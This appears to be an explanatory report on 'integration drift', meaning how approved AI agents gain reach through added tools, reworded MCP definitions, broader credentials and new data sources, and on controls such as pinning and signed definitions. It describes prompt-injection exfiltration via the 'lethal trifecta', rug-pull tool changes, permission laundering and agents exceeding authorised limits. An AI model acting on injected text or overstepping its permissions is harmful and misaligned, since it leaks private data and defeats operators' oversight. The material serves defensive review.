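# When approved AI systems gain new tools and data connections

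## What an approval covers and what can change afterwards

Companies and public bodies usually review an AI system before they put it to work. Reviewers approve a particular model together with the software tools it can use, the credentials that give it access to other systems, and the data it can read. After approval, operators connect more tools, vendors update existing ones, and administrators replace credentials. In time, the system can read or alter things that no reviewer considered. Security specialists, regulators and researchers disagree about which of these changes should send a system back for review. Much of the disagreement is about how AI systems connect to other software.

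### From language model to agent

A large language model takes in text and produces text. It can draft an email but cannot send one until a developer supplies a tool, which is a function in ordinary software that the model can call. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six national cyber security agencies, describes such a system as a model plus external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows, able to run without continuous human intervention.

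*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how a tool call proceeds. The application gives the model a set of tool definitions, and the model produces a structured request that names one tool and fills in its inputs. The application executes the request and returns the result to the model, which takes it into account in its next step. The model has no direct access to the database or the mail server, and it can only request tools that the application has shown it.

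Most large agent developers now handle this traffic through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard AI applications use to discover and call external tools. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to its release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An MCP server is a program, often run by a third party, that offers tools over MCP. It may run on the same computer as the AI application or remotely, and its publisher may be an AI company, a bank, a maker of office software or a lone programmer. In the design described in *Architecture* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the AI application controls connections, permissions and user consent, while servers and the applications that use them "evolve independently".

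A tool definition consists of a tool's name, description and input format. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a weather tool called get_weather. Its description is "Get current weather information for a location", and its only required input is a city name or zip code, entered as text. Whoever runs the server writes the definition, and the model uses it to determine when the tool applies and what to put in the request.

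An application gets its tool definitions by asking the server for a list. Under the specification, the server must return the tools currently available to that application. This set may grow or shrink over time and may differ depending on the credential sent with the request. The specification's sample list expires after five minutes. Servers that support change notices should send one to subscribed applications when the list changes, but the sample notice doesn't include what changed, so the application has to fetch the list again to find out.

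Tools also differ in what they do. In *How are AI agents used?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Stein (2026) sorted 177,436 public MCP tools into perception tools that read data, reasoning tools that analyse it, and action tools that change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. The estimated share of use going to action tools rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein based these estimates on downloads and could not observe whether anyone called the tools afterwards, so the figures are a better guide to what people install than to what agents do.

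### Keys, tokens and reach

A tool that accesses anything private usually also needs a credential. The simplest is an API key, a secret string that a service issues so that other software can use the service. Anyone who has the key can use it. Surapani and colleagues point out that the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from an intruder who has taken over the agent's software, and that such keys tend to give access to a whole account or service.

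Access tokens are meant to give a service less access than a password would. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the internet standard on the subject, gives the example of a user who wants a printing service to print photos she keeps on a photo-sharing site. If she gave the printing service her password, it would gain broad access to her account, and she could cut it off only by changing the password. Under OAuth, she approves the request with a server that the photo site trusts, and that server issues the printing service a token limited to certain kinds of access for a set period.

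Credential scope is what an API key or access token allows its holder to read or do. Even a token's scope is coarse. For example, "email.send" permits sending email but, as Surapani and colleagues note, does not specify the recipient, the content or the task the user had in mind.

A deployed system's reach is everything it can read, change or send information to, directly or by combining its tools. Reach depends on the system's tools, credentials and data sources together, so it is harder to establish than a list of tools. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can access a user's Google Drive files through a dedicated Drive tool if the user enables it, through a browser tool with the user's login, or through a code-execution tool with suitable API tokens. A reviewer who searched the tool list for "Drive" would find only the first route.

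### What reviewers record

Before approval, a reviewer tries to establish this reach and decide whether the organisation can accept it. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, reduce this to a few questions: what the agent can do without a human, which external systems it can affect, what sensitive data it can see or remember, and whether an investigator could reconstruct an incident afterwards. The answers depend on where each tool came from, what side effects it has, how much access each credential gives, how long memories are stored, which actions need a person's consent, and what the logs keep. Surapani and colleagues would also register an owner, the permitted users and environments, the model, and whether the agent may create other agents to help it.

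The approved configuration is the model, tools, credentials, data sources and settings that were in place when the reviewers looked.

Both of those lists are proposals, and the documentation of real agents is often thin. Dutta and Moharir gave 13 open-source agents scores out of 100 for how well an investigator could reconstruct what they had done, based on factors such as logs, retention periods and fingerprints of tool definitions. Coding agents averaged 34.6, and agents that work by retrieving documents averaged 21.0. The researchers devised the scale themselves, and open-source projects may keep poorer records than a bank would. Still, a later reviewer needs much of the same material, including a record of the old tool definitions to compare with the new ones. The inventories of software components that many security teams already keep help little, because they may show that an agent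 includes a browser library without showing whether it can send an outside email unsupervised.

Even a complete record describes a system only as it was when the record was made. Part of what it describes sits on machines that the reviewing organisation does not control, where a vendor can edit a tool definition without changing the organisation's code. Some agents can also install plugins or register new MCP servers by themselves, so the configuration "may change before the next call", as Surapani and colleagues put it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies illustrate the problem with a hypothetical procurement agent. An organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only at initial deployment. Other agents come to rely on its output. When an attacker later compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's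 workflow, the attacker inherits the original permissions, which are still in force.

Comparing two records is easy once both exist. Dutta and Moharir introduced 33 changes into the records of their 13 agents, including new tools, wider permissions and missing approval steps. Their comparison program caught and correctly classified all 33. But the program could compare only what the records contained. A vendor's unannounced edit would not appear in either record unless someone had checked the server again.

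### Integration drift

Integration drift is the growing difference between the connections reviewers approved and those the system now has. These connections include tools, their definitions, the servers behind them, credentials and data sources. The term is neutral, since a change may widen the system's reach, narrow it or leave it the same.

The closest published idea is Dutta and Moharir's agentic authority drift, a change in what a deployed agent is able or permitted to do even when the model, application code and list of software components appear unchanged. Their idea is somewhat broader than the addition of tools and data connections, since it also includes looser approval requirements and changes to how the software coordinates the agent's steps. Surapani and colleagues describe tool-set drift, giving the example of an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email,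 files or payments.

Researchers also use "drift" to describe an agent's conduct. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), the word refers to an agent that exceeds its authorised limits during a task through steps that each look reasonable. Integration drift differs because other people change the limits, and the agent itself may behave impeccably. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a further case, in which a user's grant of permission stays available after the conditions that justified it have gone, although the connections may be exactly the ones the user approved.

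If a vendor replaces the language model behind an agent, the approved configuration changes even though the agent's tools and connections stay the same. According to Stein, the underlying model determines an agent's tendency towards misaligned behaviour, and the available tools determine whether that tendency can lead to harmful action. A reviewer would check a new model by testing how it behaves, and check changed connections by working out what the same behaviour could now affect.

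Accidental misconfiguration means somebody set a permission they did not intend or did not need. The Australian Signals Directorate mentions a calendar bot with access to everyone's meetings when it needed only those of the person asking. Such a fault could be present on the day of approval, when a careful reviewer could find it. Drift starts from a configuration that the reviewers did examine, and the later changes are mostly deliberate, as when somebody wants a new tool, connects it and finds that it works. The two can overlap, for example when an administrator attaches the wrong key six months after approval.

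Security staff are most likely to compare integration drift to privilege creep, which TechTarget defines as the gradual accumulation of access rights beyond what people need to do their jobs. It often begins when an employee changes roles, receives new permissions and keeps the old ones. The established remedy is periodic review. The security controls of NIST, the US standards agency, have organisations check whether each assigned privilege is still necessary and remove those that are not. Integration drift can pass that check because an agent may need every connection it has gained, even if nobody has assessed the combined system. An agent's connections can also change because a vendor rewrote a sentence, without anyone granting new rights as they would for a staff account.

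Some laws and proposals would require a developer to show that an AI system operates within stated bounds. The developer's evidence depends on the connections the system had when it was tested. Later changes to those connections (integration drift) can mean that the evidence no longer describes the system in use.

### A support assistant and five changes

Suppose a company's reviewers approve a customer-support assistant to do only three things: read the company's public help pages, read customers' messages, and file tickets in an internal queue that only staff see. Staff read the tickets and reply to the customers themselves. The ticket tool comes from an MCP server that an outside vendor maintains, and the server's API key allows it only to create tickets.

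Over the following year five things change:

- (A) The vendor rewords the description of the ticket tool. The tool's name and input format stay as they were.
- (B) The vendor moves the ticket server to a different host, so that the program now runs on another machine at another address.
- (C) An administrator replaces the ticket server's key. The old key could only create tickets, and the new one can also read all customer accounts.
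- (D) The support team adds a tool for sending email.
- (E) The IT department connects a company shared drive, which the assistant can now read.

The language model, its written instructions and the assistant's stated job of handling support requests stay the same throughout.

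## How a new or altered connection widens what an AI system can reach

When reviewers approved the support assistant, it could read from two sources, the public help pages and customers' messages, and write or send to one destination, the ticket queue. A later change can add a source or a destination, or alter what travels between the existing ones. Company staff make some of these changes knowingly. Vendors, outside correspondents and sometimes the assistant itself make others, and the company may have no record of those.

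### Added and redefined tools

Adding a tool usually leaves the clearest trace. In change D, someone on the support team has to install and configure the email tool, which adds an entry to the assistant's tool list. At least one person at the company therefore knows about the change, even if no reviewer does.

A vendor can also add a tool to a server that the company connected long ago, and nobody at the company has to install anything. When the application next fetches the server's list of tools, it finds the new one and can offer it to the model. Tools in the Model Context Protocol are designed so that the model can "discover and invoke tools automatically".

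Redefining a tool takes even less work. In an example from Model Context Protocol's guide to its TypeScript software kit, the vendor uses one line of code to change a tool's description from "Run the weekly report" to "Run the weekly report and email it", while the tool keeps its name. The server then sends the same tool-list-changed notification as when a vendor registers or disables a tool, so the application cannot tell from the notification whether a tool can now send email or has been disabled.

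Under the July 2026 specification, an application has to request these notifications. Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) describes a stream that the application opens and keeps open, specifying which kinds of notification it wants. The server must not send any other kind, so an application that doesn't request notifications of tool changes won't receive them. Even an application that requests them may not receive them, because the specification only recommends that servers send them.

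Expiry times on tool lists fill part of this gap. McCaffrey (2026), in *TTL for List Results*, proposed them partly because many applications and servers have trouble keeping such streams open. An application should fetch an expired list again when it next needs it, but may keep using the old one if the server is down. The vendor may still change the tools before the list expires.

Both mechanisms help the application stay up to date, but neither requires a person to compare the new definition with the old one or approve it again. The specification's human checks apply when the model uses a tool. An application should show people which tools the model can see, show them the inputs before a call, and let them refuse it. Someone who sees a request to run the weekly report with the same inputs as last week has little reason to refuse.

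Applications also handle the notification differently. In *MCP*, a feature request on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user reported that Cursor's command-line version ignores the notification and keeps the old tool list until the session restarts. The user wanted this fixed because it prevents a server from loading tools on demand. Ignoring the notification doesn't protect the operator either, because the new definitions arrive at the next restart without anyone having checked them.

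A server's behaviour can change while its tool definitions stay the same, because a definition is only text and the vendor can rewrite the program behind it. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, includes servers whose behaviour changes after an audit. If only the program changes, the tool list stays the same and there is no list notification, so an operator would have to test the tool again or learn of the change from the vendor.

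### Moved endpoints and broader credentials

In change B, the vendor moves the ticket server to a new endpoint, the address at which an application contacts it, and somebody at the company probably has to enter that address in the assistant's settings. If the vendor had kept the address but moved the server to a different machine, perhaps at another hosting company, the operator might never have known. Shen and colleagues write that MCP doesn't require servers to prove their identity cryptographically, and that trust depends on the server's web address or its location on the local computer. The name a server gives for itself doesn't reliably identify it because, according to the specification, two servers may use the same name.

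If an endpoint moves, the assistant still has the same two sources and one destination, but a different party may operate the machine that receives the tickets. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists a tighter version of a related rule among the changes in its July 2026 revision. Applications must not reuse credentials issued by one authorization server (the server that issues access tokens) with another, and must register again when the authorization server changes. Moving only the tool server would not trigger this rule.

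Change C broadens a credential. The tool list may stay the same or grow, since the tools a server offers can depend on the credential. With the new key, the ticket server can read every customer account, but the assistant still can't request those accounts unless the server gives it a way to. If the vendor's program began including account details in the confirmation it returns for each ticket, the assistant would have a third source, even though its tool list hadn't changed since the day of approval.

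An administrator who installs a new key may not know that it grants broader access than the old one. A reviewer who compared only tool lists would miss the change.

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* warns administrators that changing an app's permission does not revoke access already granted at the outside service, so that access may remain broad after an administrator narrows the permission in ChatGPT.

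### Data, memory, skills and sub-agents

In change E, the IT department connects a shared drive. The department knows about this connection but may not know what else the assistant can do. Some products also copy data from a connected service so that the model can search it. OpenAI notes that limits on an app's actions do not necessarily restrict what the model retrieves from those copies, so an administrator who switches off every action in a storage app may still leave its documents readable by the model.

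People who have never worked with an AI system can affect how much of a data source it can reach. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, the data an agent can reach in practice depends on permissions in the source system, app scopes, the connectors that administrators enable, and how the agent logs in. If a manager shares another folder with the account the agent uses, the agent can read that folder. The change appears in the drive's sharing records, where someone reviewing the agent is unlikely to look.

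An AI system's reach or its exposure to outsiders can also grow when new content appears in a source it already reads. For example, an employee might save a payroll file in a folder the assistant already reads, or a stranger might write to the support address. Integration drift does not include these cases, because no connection has changed. Anyone who can write to the source can add such content, and the operator would notice only by examining it.

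Memory lets an agent keep text from one task and use it in another, so it is a destination in the earlier task and a source in the later one. A customer's message on Monday could influence an email on Friday even if no single task involved both. In OpenAI's overview, the data an agent can access includes custom MCP servers, scheduled triggers, files the agent has generated and, where an administrator or user has enabled it, memory. Dutta and Moharir list longer-lasting memory as a change in authority.

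A skill is a saved procedure that an agent can follow. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026), the company introduced a feature in June 2026 for its Codex app on Macs that lets a user demonstrate a workflow once and turn it into a reusable skill. The skill can use browser actions, plugins and control of the computer. An ordinary user can make this change, and a reviewer watching for new connections wouldn't notice it, because the skill combines tools that are already there.

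A sub-agent is another agent that handles part of a task for the main agent. It may have its own tools and credentials, so the main agent's reach includes whatever it can get the sub-agent to do. A developer who adds a sub-agent knows about it, but if the main agent creates one during a task, the operator may find out only from the logs.

### The April 2026 update to four ChatGPT apps

Most changes of this kind are routine product improvements. In April 2026, OpenAI updated the apps that connect ChatGPT to Box and Dropbox (file storage), Notion (notes and documents) and Linear (software project tracking). OpenAI's notice, *Updated Box, Notion, Linear, and Dropbox apps*, posted the day after the rollout, said the new versions added actions, including the ability to write "where supported". No attacker was involved, and many customers presumably wanted the new features.

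The notice listed each app's scopes. Linear's were read and write. Box's included one named "root_readwrite", which suggests permission to read and change files throughout an account. Dropbox's covered reading and writing file contents, and one was named "sharing.write". If that scope lets the app share files with people outside the company, as its name suggests, then a connection that someone approved for looking up information can also send files out.

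The notice listed no scopes for Notion, so a reviewer who relied on scope changes to detect new powers would have had nothing to compare for that app.

OpenAI told administrators to review existing scopes and re-authorize the apps where needed. Users might also have to reconnect Box, Notion and Linear before using the new versions. An attentive operator therefore had several chances to notice the wider access, more than when an MCP server rewords a definition. But someone who reconnected an app only because it had stopped working might have approved the wider access without considering it.

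OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes a setting for actions added to an app later. For an app on custom settings, administrators can enable all new actions, only read-only ones, or none. If the app supports this control, approving a broader scope at the outside service does not automatically make new actions available in ChatGPT. Some apps do not support it, and administrators can manage access to those apps but not to their individual actions.

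The Slack app changed in a similar way that June. According to OpenAI's release notes, business users could already search Slack through ChatGPT and could now also ask it to join channels, create reminders and upload files. Some of these actions needed further scopes or approval from a Slack administrator.

### Counting paths from source to destination

The support assistant's model can use anything it has read for a request when deciding what to write. A cautious reviewer therefore assumes that information from any source can reach any destination. The number of paths is the number of sources multiplied by the number of destinations.

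| Configuration | Sources | Destinations | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| As approved | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Email added | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Shared drive added | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Email and shared drive added | 3 | 2 | 6 |

Suppose one reviewer checks the email tool against the approved configuration and finds two new paths to outside email, one from the help pages and one from customers' messages. Another reviewer checks the shared drive against the same configuration and finds one new path, from the drive to the ticket queue, where only staff can see the result. Together they have found three new paths, but the system has gained four. The company would most want to know about the fourth, from the private drive to outside email, which exists only when both connections are present.

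The same thing happens with larger numbers. If a system starts with *s* sources and *d* destinations and gains *a* sources and *b* destinations, the number of new paths is

(*s* + *a*)(*d* + *b*) − *sd* = *ad* + *sb* + *ab*.

Reviewing each new connection separately against the original configuration covers the paths from new sources to existing destinations and from existing sources to new destinations, but misses those from new sources to new destinations. The number of missed paths is the number of new sources multiplied by the number of new destinations, so adding one of each leaves one path unreviewed, and adding five of each leaves 25.

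The gap depends on what the reviewers use as their baseline. If the second reviewer starts from the system as it now runs, including the email tool, they can see the path from drive to email. In the example, the support team adds one connection and the IT department adds the other, so neither may know what the current system includes. Counting paths also treats them all as equally serious, although emailing someone a public help page does no harm. A path shows only that information could travel that way. The application may still restrict recipients or require a person to approve each message.

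*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "permission laundering" for cases in which an agent passes every check on its individual tools but still produces an unsafe result. In the paper's example, an agent reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary outside, and its permissions allow each step.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that two agents, neither of which can reach a forbidden capability alone, may reach it when combined. The smallest case needs three capabilities. For the support assistant, these could be reading private files, sending messages outside, and leaking private files, which requires the other two. The proof depends on this joint requirement, because if every capability followed from a single other one, anything the combined agent could reach would trace back to one starting capability, and the agent that had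 it could have got there alone.

The paper presents the counterexample as deliberately minimal and does not claim that it is mathematically new. The counterexample shows that approving parts one at a time cannot guarantee that the whole is safe. It does not show how often unsafe combinations occur, and it is not an argument against reviewing the assembled system.

### Private data, untrusted text and an outward channel

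Some combinations of connections are much more dangerous than others. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Willison (2025) identified three properties that together let an outsider steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. He had earlier coined the term "prompt injection" for attacks that mix an outsider's instructions into the text a model processes.

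The danger arises because a language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents as one sequence of text, and cannot reliably distinguish whose instructions it should follow. A message from a stranger can therefore influence what the agent does. If the agent can also read confidential files and send information out, the stranger may be able to obtain those files through the agent's existing access, without breaking into anything.

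Removing any one of the three properties blocks this kind of theft. Without access to private data, the agent has nothing confidential to leak. Without an outward channel, a manipulated agent can't send the data to the attacker, though it may still damage records or mislead staff. If the agent never reads untrusted text, an outsider can't direct it through what it reads, though it may still send a file to the wrong person by mistake.

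The support assistant has read untrusted text since it was approved, because anyone can write to it as a customer. The reviewers could accept this while its output went only to an internal queue. Adding email lets it send information outside the company, and adding the drive gives it access to the company's private documents. Email alone carries some risk, since customers' messages may contain personal details that other customers should not see, but the drive greatly increases what an attacker could steal.

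Willison points out that any tool that makes a web request, even to load an image, can send information out, and so can a link that the user clicks. A reviewer who counted only tools with names like "send" or "post" would miss some of these destinations. A reviewer could also miss that a tool that reads email adds more than private data, because anyone who knows the address can put text in the inbox.

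A single connection can have all three properties. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which connects agents to the code-hosting site. An agent using it could read public reports that anyone can file, access private code, and publish proposed changes where others could see them. A company that added this server to an otherwise harmless assistant would give it all three properties in one change.

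Vendors fixed most of the earlier attacks Willison had collected, usually by closing the channel that sent data out of their own product. They cannot do this for a customer who combines tools from several suppliers, because no single supplier controls the combination. Willison was also sceptical of products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying different wordings. He advised people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three properties at once. To follow that advice, an operator has to check which of the three the system already has whenever somebody adds a connection.

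### Which tools people are adding

Stein's study of public MCP tools offers some evidence on the kinds of connection people add. Stein began with 73,338 possible servers from GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, then removed duplicates, unrelated code and servers without clearly defined tools. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. A language model sorted the tools by type, and fourteen people who each checked 100 tools agreed with it 81% of the time.

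Stein estimated use by matching 3,854 of the servers to their monthly downloads from two large software repositories. Over the study's 16 months, action tools' share of this estimated use rose from 27% to 65%, and from 21% to 71% for servers published by registered companies. Action tools made up only 36% of all published tools, so people were installing them disproportionately often.

A perception tool mainly adds a source to the system's paths, and an action tool mainly adds a destination. The trend suggests that a newly installed tool is now more likely to resemble the support team's email tool than a connection to help pages. The number of public tools also grew, from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026.

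General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or run any code, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads. Of those downloads, 94% were of tools that could take actions. Counting paths works poorly for a browser because every website it can open may be both a source and a destination. Stein makes a related point about oversight: a tool that transfers cryptocurrency has clear risks, whereas a browser can download either a necessary file or malware.

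The calculation counts installations rather than calls, and it assumes that each installation of a server means one use of every tool on it. If a server has nine tools that read and one that writes, each download adds nine uses to the perception count and one to the action count, whatever the agent did. The download data also omit ready-made connectors inside products such as ChatGPT and many servers that run remotely. The four apps OpenAI updated in April would not have appeared in the data.

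Developers are somewhat overrepresented in the data. Tools for IT work made up 90% of the downloads but 80% of the uses recorded on Smithery in 2025. Stein cautions that the data may mostly reflect what developers try out rather than what companies run every day. But the rise in action tools is large enough that it probably reflects a real change in what developers install. The study also did not follow individual servers over time, so it does not estimate how often a tool changes after someone connects it.

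### Whether a general procedure could find every leak

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no program can determine, for every possible permission system, whether access could ever spread to someone who should not have it.

They represented a system as a table. Each row is a subject, such as a user or a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file. The cell where they meet lists the subject's rights over the object, such as reading or owning it. Commands change the table. A command checks that certain rights are present, then carries out a fixed series of operations, each of which adds or deletes a right or creates or destroys a subject or object. One command might let the owner of a file give another user the right to read it.

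A right leaks when a command adds it to a cell that did not already contain it. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, could leak a particular right.

The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Harrison and colleagues showed how a permission table can imitate one:

- Each square of the tape becomes a subject, and the symbol on it becomes a right that the subject has over itself.
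- Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the squares in order.
- Another right marks the machine's position and its current state.
- Each move of the machine becomes a command, and when the machine goes past the last square used so far, the command creates a new subject.

A chosen right enters the table if and only if the Turing machine reaches its final state. Mathematicians already knew that no procedure can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will reach that state. A procedure that answered the safety question for every permission system could determine this, so it cannot exist.

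The result does not apply to some restricted systems, such as those in which every command performs only one operation. For these, a procedure can always decide whether a right may leak. Tripunitara and Li later found that part of the original argument about these systems wrongly ignored deletions, and they gave a corrected proof in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. The restriction is severe, because even a command that creates a file and makes its creator the owner performs two operations.

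The question is also decidable if commands cannot create new subjects or objects, because the table then has only finitely many possible states, but the analysis may take impractically long for a large table. *Foundational Results*, a chapter in the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, describes a more useful result from 1976, in which Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system where the question can be answered in time proportional to the system's size.

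The theorem therefore rules out a universal checker but not the analysis of a particular deployment, as Harrison and colleagues stressed. The support assistant has a fixed set of tools and cannot grant permissions or create other agents, so a reviewer can list its six paths by hand even after it gains email and the drive. An agent that creates sub-agents and passes rights to them is closer to the systems in the proof, which depend on creating new subjects without limit. If an operator caps the number of sub-agents and fixes which rights they may receive, the question becomes answerable again in principle, though perhaps not quickly.

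The 1976 model also captures little about where information goes. When the assistant emails a document from the shared drive, it uses its own rights to read and send. The recipient gets the contents without gaining any right over the drive. Harrison and colleagues could represent such a transfer only indirectly, as a right to read that appears briefly in the table. A check only for lasting changes in rights could therefore pass a system that lets information move from the drive to email.

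Their safety test also requires a judgement about trust. An owner can always share a file, so the test is informative only if the analyst first removes from the table the subjects whom the owner trusts not to pass rights on. A company might trust its own assistant in this way. But if the assistant reads messages from strangers and cannot reliably tell their instructions from the company's, the analyst should leave it in the table.

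## The view that any change to the configuration should reopen approval

When reviewers approved the support assistant, they examined a system with two sources of information, one destination and a key that could only create tickets. They based their approval on that configuration. On the strictest view, the approval lapses when any part of the configuration changes, however minor the change looks and whoever made it.

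### The case for a strict rule

Somebody has to work out how a change affects the rest of the system before deciding that it is too small to review, and that is much of the work of a review. In Change A, the vendor only rewords the description of the ticket tool, but the model uses that description to decide what to put in a ticket. If the new wording included "full customer details", the assistant might start copying card numbers into a queue that all the support staff can read. The person who calls a change minor is often the person who wants it, and a rule that covers every change doesn't depend on that person's judgement.

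Risk scores aren't yet a reliable way to decide which changes need review. Dutta and Moharir scored their 13 agents with two formulas. The formulas ranked the agents in a broadly similar order, with a correlation of 0.73, but put an agent in the same risk category only 46% of the time. Dutta and Moharir scored whole agents rather than changes, but a company that reviewed only changes above a certain score could have the same problem, because its choice of formula would determine which changes a reviewer saw.

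A strict rule also helps reviewers see what new connections make possible in combination. Two reviewers each compared one new connection with the assistant's original configuration, and both missed that data could move from the shared drive to outside email. If adding the email tool reopens the approval, the company has to update its record of the approved configuration before the IT department connects the drive, so the second reviewer can see both connections. This works only if the company finishes one review before it starts the next.

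Surapani and colleagues come close to this view. They want an agent to be reapproved or rescoped (given permissions adjusted to fit the task) after an operator adds a tool, a tool's input format changes, or the agent delegates work to a sub-agent, because these changes can give an agent new powers without anyone deploying new code. For example, the support team might keep its new email tool but restrict it to addresses inside the company. They also list removing a tool and changing the prompt or model among the reasons to revoke an agent's credentials. They would let operators suspend an agent without deleting its record, so that investigators could still see what it had been allowed to do.

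NHIMG, an industry group concerned with the identities of software and machines, is stricter. If a tool's schema, allowed actions, prompts, connectors or downstream permissions change, it would treat the earlier approval as invalid until somebody reviews the new version. A change in downstream permissions would presumably include a manager sharing a folder with the account an agent uses, even if nobody changed the agent itself.

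One objection is that some reasons for an approval still hold after a change. If the vendor withdrew the ticket tool, for example, the assistant would lose the only place it can send data and gain no new way to send it. A defender of the strict rule could answer that a removal can also take away a safeguard, such as a tool that strips card numbers from messages. A brief review would usually be enough to check, and the rule doesn't require a longer one.

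Surapani and colleagues warn that asking people to reauthorize too often during long tasks tires them and leads them to grant broad "remember my approval" permissions. They also warn that heavy governance drives people to create agents outside the official process. The rule's practical value therefore depends partly on how many reviews it creates.

### From inventory to blocked tool

To apply the rule, an organisation needs an inventory of what it approved, such as the AgentRiskBOM record that Dutta and Moharir propose. The record covers the agent's tools, credentials, memory, logs and prompts, the software that coordinates its steps, its links to other agents and the origin of the record itself. An organisation can mark a field as unknown, which makes the format easier to adopt but leaves a later reviewer with nothing to compare against for that field.

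The next step is to fingerprint each tool definition. Software first puts the definition into a standard form, so that a harmless reordering of its fields doesn't count as a change. It then runs the result through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string, the fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, and changing even a comma produces a different one. Pinning means recording the fingerprint at approval and refusing any definition that doesn't match it.

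Each time the application fetches a server's list of tools, it recalculates the tools' fingerprints and compares them with the approved ones. If a tool's fingerprint matches, the model can use the tool. If the fingerprint differs, or the tool has no approved fingerprint, the application blocks the tool and sends the old and new definitions to a reviewer. The reviewer can approve the new definition, and its fingerprint then replaces the old one, or leave the tool blocked.

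After change A, the assistant would be unable to file tickets until somebody had read the vendor's new description. Customers' messages would go unanswered in the meantime, unless the vendor still offered the old version.

Fingerprints of tool definitions cover only part of the inventory. They would not show that a developer had disabled the agent's logs, lengthened its memory or switched to another model provider. Dutta and Moharir's comparison program can catch such changes if the organisation has recorded them, so an operator would need to run it before each release as well as checking fingerprints.

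### Signed and versioned definitions

A fingerprint shows that a definition has changed but not who changed it. In *ETDI*, Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) propose an extension to MCP that would also establish who wrote the definition. They point out that a standard MCP definition includes nothing an application could use to verify its author or detect tampering.

Under the proposal, the vendor creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. It uses the private key to sign the tool's whole definition, including its name, description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions. The application checks the signature with the public key. An impostor could copy the ticket tool's name and description word for word but could not sign the copy as the vendor without the private key.

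The application then compares the definition with the last one the user approved:

- If the tool is new, or has a higher version number, the application asks for approval.
- If the version number is the same but the fingerprint differs, it logs possible tampering and asks for approval again.
- If the version number is lower, the organisation's policy determines whether to allow the tool, warn the user or block it.

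A vendor therefore can't avoid the check by editing a definition and leaving its version number alone. Bhatt and colleagues first require a new version for any change to the definition, but later mention only changes to security-relevant parts such as permissions and input formats. A reworded description might not need a new version number under the narrower rule, but the fingerprint check would still detect the change.

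The proposal is partly a defence against the "rug pull", in which a vendor, or an attacker who has taken over its server, gets approval for a harmless tool and then changes it. A signature alone gives little protection if the vendor turns malicious or its private key is stolen, because the harmful definition would also have a valid signature. The defence then depends on whoever is asked to approve the change. In the proposal's sample code that is the user, who may be in the middle of a task and want the tool to work. A company could send the request to its reviewers instead.

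Bhatt and colleagues published working code but no experiment. They acknowledge that repeated approval requests are hard to design well and that the scheme needs wide adoption by vendors and application developers. A Python package, *Model Context Protocol Python SDK with ETDI Security*, works with existing MCP servers, but those servers don't sign their definitions, so an operator still has to decide whether to trust their tools. Sharif also included signed tool definitions and pinning in an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone may submit as a possible internet standard.

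### Stored copies in ChatGPT and AWS

ChatGPT already applies a version of the strict rule to the MCP servers that companies connect themselves. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT stores a "frozen" snapshot of a server's tools and their inputs when an administrator first approves the connection. If the developer later changes the server, ChatGPT doesn't apply the changes until an administrator reviews and publishes an update.

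The administrator gets the update by pressing a Refresh button in the workspace settings. In the Enterprise and Edu versions, new actions are off by default, and ChatGPT shows the old and new versions of any existing action that changed.

Freezing a tool's definition, unlike blocking the tool, would let the support assistant keep filing tickets after change A. The model would still read the approved description, and the vendor's new wording would be held in the settings until an administrator looked at it.

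OpenAI warns that calls to a tool can fail when the server no longer matches the snapshot. A compatible change, such as a new optional input, may cause no problems, but after an incompatible change, an administrator has to refresh the tools before people can continue. The error message doesn't suggest an update, and ChatGPT doesn't notify administrators that an app needs review, so an administrator might first hear of a vendor's change from a colleague whose tool has stopped working.

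OpenAI treats tools in publicly listed plugins in a similar way, except that it reviews them itself. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, jbrodriguez reported that a small change to one tool description didn't appear in ChatGPT, even after the plugin was reinstalled. Someone replied that ChatGPT stores published definitions as a reviewed snapshot. To change a tool's description, name or input format, or to change the list of tools, the developer has to create a new version, have the server scanned again and submit the new version for review. The person who replied also advised developers to keep an old tool running until its replacement has passed review, because removing or renaming it could break the published version.

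In *MCP App updates / notification*, another developer, Shay-NoodleSeed, complained that users had to reconnect an app after each update but weren't notified. To users, the app "simply stops working", and they contacted the developer for help. The reply called this a known limitation. Two forum threads can't show how often such failures happen, but they match the problems described in OpenAI's documentation.

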